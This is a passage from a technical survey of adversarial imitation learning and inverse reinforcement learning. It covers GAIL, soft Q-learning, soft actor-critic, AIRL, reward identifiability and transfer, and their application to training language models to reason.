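In the largest follow-up, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues at Google trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. They found that adversarial imitation could work very well, but that some of its apparent success came from a bias in the reward. GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so an agent collects more reward by making the episode last longer. In Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, an episode ends early if the robot falls, so this bias alone is enough for the robot to learn to stay upright. The alternative reward log D is always negative and encourages the agent to end the episode quickly. Without a correction for episode length, GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on such tasks, but with the correction this lead disappeared. The bias may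 therefore explain some of GAIL's success with the same four robots in 2016.

Orsini and colleagues also compared demonstrations by trained agents with demonstrations by people, on two tasks in which a simulated hand opens a door or hammers a nail. The best settings depended on who gave the demonstrations. With human data, for example, the discriminator worked better if it saw only states and not actions. Two tasks are too few for a general rule, but the result casts doubt on the common practice of testing imitation methods only on demonstrations by trained agents. Ho and Ermon had expected that starting GAIL from a cloned policy would speed it up considerably. Orsini and colleagues tested this and found very little gain on most tasks, because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly spoiled the policy.

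Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave each method the same tuning budget on four simulated robots, and GAIL scored below behavioral cloning on three of them. The best newer method replaced the discriminator with a fixed measure of similarity to the expert's data. Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. But their test disadvantaged methods that rely on reinforcement learning. On the walking robot, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used reached only about half the demonstrators' score even when trained on the true reward.

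*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) used GAIL and cloning to train policies for Klask, a board game in which two players use magnets under the board to knock a ball into each other's goal. GAIL's discriminator correctly learned that experts stay near the ball, but its output moved only between 0.50 and 0.52 as the researchers varied the distance to the ball, and the policy played poorly. An output near 1/2 therefore does not prove good imitation. The researchers warn that the learner could command speeds five times higher than the expert's, so the discriminator may have relied on speed rather than distance. With 60 times more data, cloning predicted the expert's actions better but did not close the gap in goals.

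Even so, large robotics projects adopted cloning. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe it as the main basis of modern large-scale robot control, usually with policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time. On two simulated tasks, policies that committed to 25 actions at once worked, while policies that chose each action separately failed almost completely, even with effectively unlimited data. The reason is still unclear.

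*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies GAIL's adversarial game to language models. A critic learns to distinguish a model's answers from an expert's, while the model learns to write answers that pass as the expert's. The model can therefore be trained on problems whose answers no program can check.

### Soft Q-learning

Ziebart used the soft Bellman equations to explain behaviour. The same equations can also produce behaviour if someone supplies the reward. The agent then maximises

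Σ E[r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s))]

where the temperature α sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. If one action's Q-value is 1 higher than the other's, the agent picks it 73% of the time at α = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at α = 0.1. As α approaches zero, this becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has several sources besides Ziebart's work. Hilbert Kappen derived maximum-entropy policies for continuous control problems in 2005, and Emanuel Todorov found a class of problems in 2007 for which the equations become linear. Marc Toussaint treated control as probabilistic inference in 2009. Konrad Rawlik and colleagues in 2012 and Roy Fox and colleagues in 2016 developed learning rules for soft Q-values. These methods generally relied on tables of states or on simple distributions such as Gaussians.

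Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, extended the approach to neural networks and continuous actions. With continuous actions, the sum in the soft value becomes an integral:

V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) da

When Q is a neural network, this integral has no closed form, and there is no direct way to draw actions in proportion to exp(Q/α). Soft Q-learning estimates the integral by importance sampling, as guided cost learning does for Z, but over single actions instead of whole trajectories. To draw actions, it trains a second network, the sampler, which turns a state and random noise into an action.

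The sampler learns by Stein variational gradient descent. For a given state, it proposes a batch of actions, and the algorithm computes a direction in which to move each one. One part of the direction points towards higher Q-values. The other pushes the actions away from each other, so that they spread over every good option instead of all gathering at a peak of Q.

Training alternates between acting and learning. The agent chooses actions with the sampler and stores each step in a replay memory. The algorithm then draws past steps from the memory, moves Q(s,a) for each one towards r + γV(s′), and updates the sampler to follow the new Q.

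Haarnoja and colleagues compared soft Q-learning with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a single best action for each state. They built tasks in which an early commitment could be a mistake:

- **Swimmer.** A simulated snake earns reward for speed in either direction, but there is a large bonus beyond a finish line on one side. Every soft Q-learning run ended up swimming towards the bonus, compared with 80% of DDPG runs.
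- **Maze.** A four-legged robot must choose between two passages that look the same at first, one of which is blocked. Every soft Q-learning run found the open passage, compared with 60% of DDPG runs.

They also trained the four-legged robot to walk in any direction and then placed it in corridors. The soft policy had learned to walk in every direction, so it adapted faster than a DDPG policy starting from scratch. A DDPG policy pretrained the same way had settled on one arbitrary direction, which made it a poor starting point.

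These tasks were chosen to reward keeping several options open, so they don't show that soft Q-learning is better in general. A year later, three of its four creators wrote that earlier maximum-entropy methods had generally not beaten the best alternatives when learning from scratch.

### Soft actor-critic

That assessment comes from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, who identified the sampler as a weak point. Soft Q-learning estimates the Q-values of the optimal policy, and it converges only if the sampler reproduces that policy well. Soft actor-critic instead estimates the Q-values of whatever policy the agent currently has. The soft value is then an average over that policy's own actions:

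V(s) = E[Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)]

One sampled action is enough for an unbiased estimate, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute the integral. It restricts the policy to a family of simple distributions, usually Gaussians, and improves it by moving it towards the member closest to exp(Q/α)/Z in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Z does not depend on the new policy, so it doesn't affect the gradient and never has to be computed. For problems with finitely many actions, the researchers proved that alternating the exact versions of these two steps converges to the best policy in the family.

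Soft actor-critic's Gaussian policy has only one peak, so it can't represent a choice like going left or right around an obstacle but not through it. Soft Q-learning was built for that kind of choice. But soft actor-critic clearly outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks and gave similar results from one run to the next.

Soft actor-critic was still sensitive to the temperature α, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving α. In a second paper that year, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) had the algorithm adjust α to keep the policy's average entropy near a target. This largely removed the need to tune α by hand. They used the new version to train a real four-legged robot to walk and a robotic hand to manipulate objects from camera images.

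### The same formula in language-model training

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next token, a word or part of one. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula for the best policy, π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), where β is the strength of the penalty and V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β). This is Ziebart's policy multiplied by the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, the second token's Q-value is 1 higher and β = 1, the second token's probability rises to 23%. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Advantage Matching* that the formula reduces to maximum-entropy reinforcement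 learning if the reference model makes every token equally likely. Brown and colleagues built a training algorithm on the formula and tested it on summaries and dialogue with a model of about a billion parameters. It balanced reward and penalty about as well as the standard algorithm, PPO, and another language model preferred its outputs more often.

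## Recovering a reusable reward with AIRL

A policy copied from an expert may fail when conditions change, such as when a wall moves or a robot loses the use of a leg. Anyone who knows the expert's reward can then train a new policy. GAIL provides no such reward, and the cost that guided cost learning found for pouring almonds was of little use to a new policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn a reward that still works after the environment changes. Their method, AIRL, keeps the discriminator that contains the policy's probabilities, but applies it to single steps and separates the reward from the other things the discriminator learns.

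### From whole trajectories to single steps

Nobody had reported a working version of the GAN form of guided cost learning, so Fu and colleagues built one and called it GAN-GCL. Its discriminator judges whole trajectories, and they found that it overfits easily and gives the policy a poor learning signal. AIRL's discriminator judges one action at a time:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

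Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's policy takes action a in state s, and f is the function to be learned. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The expected sum of this reward over a trajectory is the expected sum of f plus the policy's entropy. The policy step is therefore maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. exp(f(s,a)) must then equal the expert's probability of the action, so f = log π_E(a|s). In Ziebart's model an action has probability exp(Q − V), so f equals Q − V, the advantage. For an expert who goes left 80% of the time, f is log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for left and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for right, whereas GAIL ends up giving both actions the same reward. But log π_E is also the trivial reward that Rawat and Rust warned about, which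 only restates the expert's behaviour.

### Why the advantage does not transfer

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward never changes the optimal policy, for any function Φ of the state. Adding such a term is called reward shaping. Along a trajectory, the term adds each later state's Φ on arrival and subtracts it at the next step, leaving only the starting state's Φ, which no action can affect.

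Suppose an agent stands at a junction. The left door leads to a goal room, the right door leads to an empty room, and the episode ends after either. The true reward is 1 in the goal room and 0 elsewhere. Ignoring entropy and discounting, the value is 1 at the junction, 1 in the goal room and 0 in the empty room. Using this value as Φ gives the advantage:

- going left pays 0 + 1 − 1 = 0
- going right pays 0 + 0 − 1 = −1
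- being in the goal room pays 1 + 0 − 1 = 0

Going left is still better than going right by 1, as it is under the true reward. If the passage from the left door to the goal is then blocked and one from the right door is opened, a reward stored by state and action still gives 0 for left and −1 for right. A new agent trained on it therefore goes left, away from the goal, while one trained on a reward of 1 in the goal room goes right.

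This failure occurs because a reward attached to an action has the action's old destination built into it. Shaping alone does not cause it, since recalculating the formula with the new destinations would give a reward of −1 for left and 0 for right. Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered.

### Splitting the reward from the shaping

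Their remedy is to give f a fixed structure:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the state, while h absorbs the shaping. After training, the user keeps g as the reward and discards h. In the junction example, g can equal 1 in the goal room while h learns the value function. Together they reproduce the advantage, so the discriminator can still identify the expert's actions.

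Fu and colleagues prove three things about this structure:

1. **State-only rewards transfer.** Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and all states are "linked". Then any state-only reward that produces the expert's policy equals the true reward plus a constant, so it is disentangled for all dynamics.
2. **AIRL can recover the true reward.** If the dynamics are also deterministic and training reaches the optimal f, then g is the true reward plus a constant and h is the soft value plus a constant.
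3. **Only state-only rewards transfer everywhere.** A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics cannot depend on the action or the next state.

The third theorem is too strong as stated. Its proof uses a reward that depends on actions, but by the 1999 result, a reward can include γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which depends on the next state, and still be safe under any dynamics. The constant in the first two theorems is harmless only if the agent can't change how long an episode lasts. None of the theorems shows that training will find the optimal f.

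Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition fails if the agent must move from a hall to one of two rooms, A or B, and then back again. Suppose the true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in the hall. Without discounting, a reward of 0 in A, −2 in B and 1 in the hall gives every round trip the same total, so it leads to the same behaviour. If a new environment lets the agent stay where it is, the true reward keeps it in A and the other reward keeps it in the hall. Allowing the agent to stay put during training would have linked all three states and ruled out the second reward.

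Determinism also matters because Fu and colleagues say they use Ziebart's causal-entropy model but write the probability of a trajectory in the 2008 form. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a trajectory is the causal entropy plus the randomness of the environment's transitions. That randomness is zero when outcomes are certain, so the two models then agree. Otherwise they differ, as in the gamble between 0 and ±2. The proof that AIRL solves the IRL problem is therefore exact only for deterministic environments, although AIRL's policy step always uses causal entropy.

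### A moved wall and a disabled ant

The first test used small random environments with 16 states, only one of which had a reward. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, AIRL learned a shaped advantage. After Fu and colleagues changed the transitions, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward led to behaviour little better than random.

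In the second test, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a maze. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. State-action rewards led the agent back to the old path, which was now blocked.

The third test used a four-legged robot, the "ant", that had learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130.3 on average over five runs. GAIL's policy scored −58.8, and new policies trained on GAN-GCL's rewards scored about −44. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

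The ant result shows that the learned reward was useful for training a very different body, but a score of 130.3 is far from the "optimal or near-optimal behavior" that the paper promises. The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because GAIL's old policy wasn't retrained on the damaged body, while AIRL's agent was trained on it from scratch. In the robot and maze experiments, the neural network was used for h, which the user discards, and the reward g was only a weighted sum, as in Ziebart's 2008 method.

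Fu and colleagues also compared the methods as plain imitators, with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL, state-action reward | AIRL, state-only reward | GAN-GCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −261.5 |
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 460.6 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | −10.6 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1811.2 | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | −670.7 |

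AIRL and GAIL scored about the same, and GAN-GCL failed on every task except the pendulum, the simplest one. However, the version of AIRL that matched GAIL is not the one whose reward transfers. That one, the state-only version, reached about half the expert's score on Half-Cheetah. As in GAIL's tests, the experts were policies trained on the true reward, so these results don't show how well AIRL works with human demonstrations.

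With the almonds, the learned cost was valid only near the current policy's behaviour. To reduce this problem, the researchers also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations, though they expected this to help only somewhat. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) cites three later studies, from 2020 to 2022, in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly in some settings.

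### How much one environment can reveal

AIRL's guarantee depends on an assumption about the reward that the demonstrations can't confirm. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what is left open without it. If an expert follows Ziebart's causal model in one environment, the rewards that explain the expert's policy are

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

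where v can be any function of the state. Setting v to zero gives the log π reward, and setting it to the true soft value gives the true reward. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The other n stay unknown however many demonstrations the expert gives.

One way to determine the reward is to let it depend only on the state, but this excludes any reward that depends on actions, such as a penalty for effort. Cao and colleagues showed that, without this restriction, the reward is determined up to a constant if it drives an expert in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) developed this two-expert approach further in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement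 Learning*.

But two environments can differ enough to pass a yes-or-no test and still be so alike that small errors in the data ruin the estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. The constant can't be determined in any environment, so the first angle between the two sets of undetermined rewards is zero. The second angle controls the transfer error, and the reward transfers better when this angle is larger.

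Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about learning a reusable reward from a single environment. They replace the linked-states condition with a requirement that P minus the identity matrix have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of the expert's state-to-state transition probabilities. They prove that a large random P almost certainly meets this requirement. They conclude from this that AIRL's poor transfer results come from unstable training, and they recommend using PPO to learn the reward and soft actor-critic to train the new policy.

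That conclusion is doubtful. The hall with two rooms meets the rank condition, yet its reward can still move from the rooms to the hall without affecting behaviour, so the condition can't guarantee transfer. The random matrices also differ from most physical environments, because they let an agent jump from any state to any other in one step, while a robot can only reach nearby positions. The proposed combination of algorithms may still help in practice, but the theory doesn't show that AIRL's original conditions are unnecessary.

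### Choosing a reward or collecting better evidence

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider the case where there is only one environment and no reason to restrict the reward. Many IRL methods in effect pick one of the possible rewards arbitrarily. Lazzati and Metelli instead derive a formula for the average of a bounded set of these rewards and plan with that average. This is a reasonable compromise, but the average may be far from the expert's actual reward.

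Economists usually settle the matter with a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one action in every state. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from such a choice and study the errors that remain. Estimating the reward in the old environment and then planning with it in the new one carries any error from the first step directly into the second. Their method solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels this error's direct, proportional effect and leaves only smaller ones. Results on a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. The guarantee applies to the normalised reward, so a precise estimate can still produce the wrong policy if the normalisation is wrong.

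Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment in which the expert gives each demonstration. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. The worst transfer error across these environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Transfer to an environment outside the set may have a further error that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

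They tested this on sets of 100 random mazes with 49 positions and three goals. A version that skipped the initial cycle did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary positions have the same reward.

In another experiment, Villin and colleagues trained each method on 100 demonstrations and measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. With a varied training set, the worst loss was 0.126 for their best version, 0.196 for taking the environments in turn, and 0.244 for IRL in a single environment. Behavioural cloning in a single environment had a worst loss of 0.200, so inferring a reward from one environment did worse than copying the actions. This suggests that not every learned reward transfers well.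 However, the environments had only 20 states and the reward had a separate weight for every state and action, so it is unclear how well the method would work with neural network rewards.

### Rewards for language-model reasoning

Developers can easily train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, but for many tasks they have only examples of good work. For those tasks they usually use supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapted AIRL to learn a reward from examples of expert reasoning.

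Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic that gives each token a probability D of belonging to good reasoning. It keeps AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), but the critic is an ordinary classifier that doesn't include the policy's probabilities. A critic trained to separate expert text from model text may learn only to recognise style, so the researchers changed the training examples. The good examples include the model's own solutions if their final answer agrees with the expert's. The bad examples are solutions with other answers and expert solutions with inserted errors. AIRL's derivation no longer applies to this classifier. Comparing final answers also comes close to checking them, at least in arithmetic, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no verifier.

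They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on school arithmetic, medical questions and a broad science test. The critic scored either the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. With the best setting for each, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and test. On arithmetic, one model reached 85.8% when the critic scored only the last token, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning. When the critic scored every token, the same model fell to 38.4% because the critic's mistakes made the reward too noisy.

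Fanconi and colleagues then reused the learned reward in two ways:

- **Choosing between answers.** The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the reward picked one. This beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 percentage points. Rewards trained with other models or on other subjects also improved the choice.
- **Finding mistakes.** The researchers put a single error into correct arithmetic solutions. The largest drop in the reward fell within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance.

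So the reward contains information that is useful beyond the policy it was trained with, but both uses only score existing solutions. Training a new model on the finished reward, as with the disabled ant, is a harder test because the new model can find and exploit the reward's mistakes.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, need only final answers as examples. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), one language model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a second model, the judge, receives only the question and the answer. The judge estimates the probability D that the answer came from the reference set, and D is the first model's only reward. They chose D over AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) because it was more stable in training. To keep the judge from becoming much better than the first model, they skip most of the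 judge's updates while its accuracy is high.

For three tasks they had a program that could check answers, but RAL used it only for evaluation:

| Task | Trained on checked answers | RAL with its best judge | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 94.9% | 0.5% |
| Reaching a target number by writing code | 85.8% | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| Converting a molecule's structure to its formula | 67.9% | 81.6% | 94.5% |

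On the first two tasks, RAL performed as well as training on checked answers, though it trained for longer. On the third it did better, possibly because the judge could give partial credit, but simple fine-tuning outperformed both. Larger judges generally worked better, and the best judge for the second and third tasks had 32 billion parameters.

Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from a title alone. People with or working towards a biomedical PhD compared a real abstract with a generated one and mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, which is about chance. The rate was 44% for abstracts the model wrote before training and between 21% and 37% for those written by three leading commercial models. Five language models acting as judges made the mistake less often, 35% of the time. The test measures how closely the generated abstracts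 resemble real ones, not their scientific merit, since the model had no research results to draw on.

RAL is closer to GAIL than to AIRL in that it is meant to produce a policy, and the user can discard the judge after training. In the multiplication task, the judge's accuracy fell towards chance as the writer improved, as GAN theory predicts, although its scores still tended to be higher for answers closer to the correct one. *Escaping the Verifier* addresses the same loss of signal by having the critic compare an expert's answer with the model's and letting it call a tie. Its derivation stays close to Ziebart's. Training raises the reward on expert answers and lowers it on the model's own, just as the 2008 gradient compares demonstrated features with expected ones.
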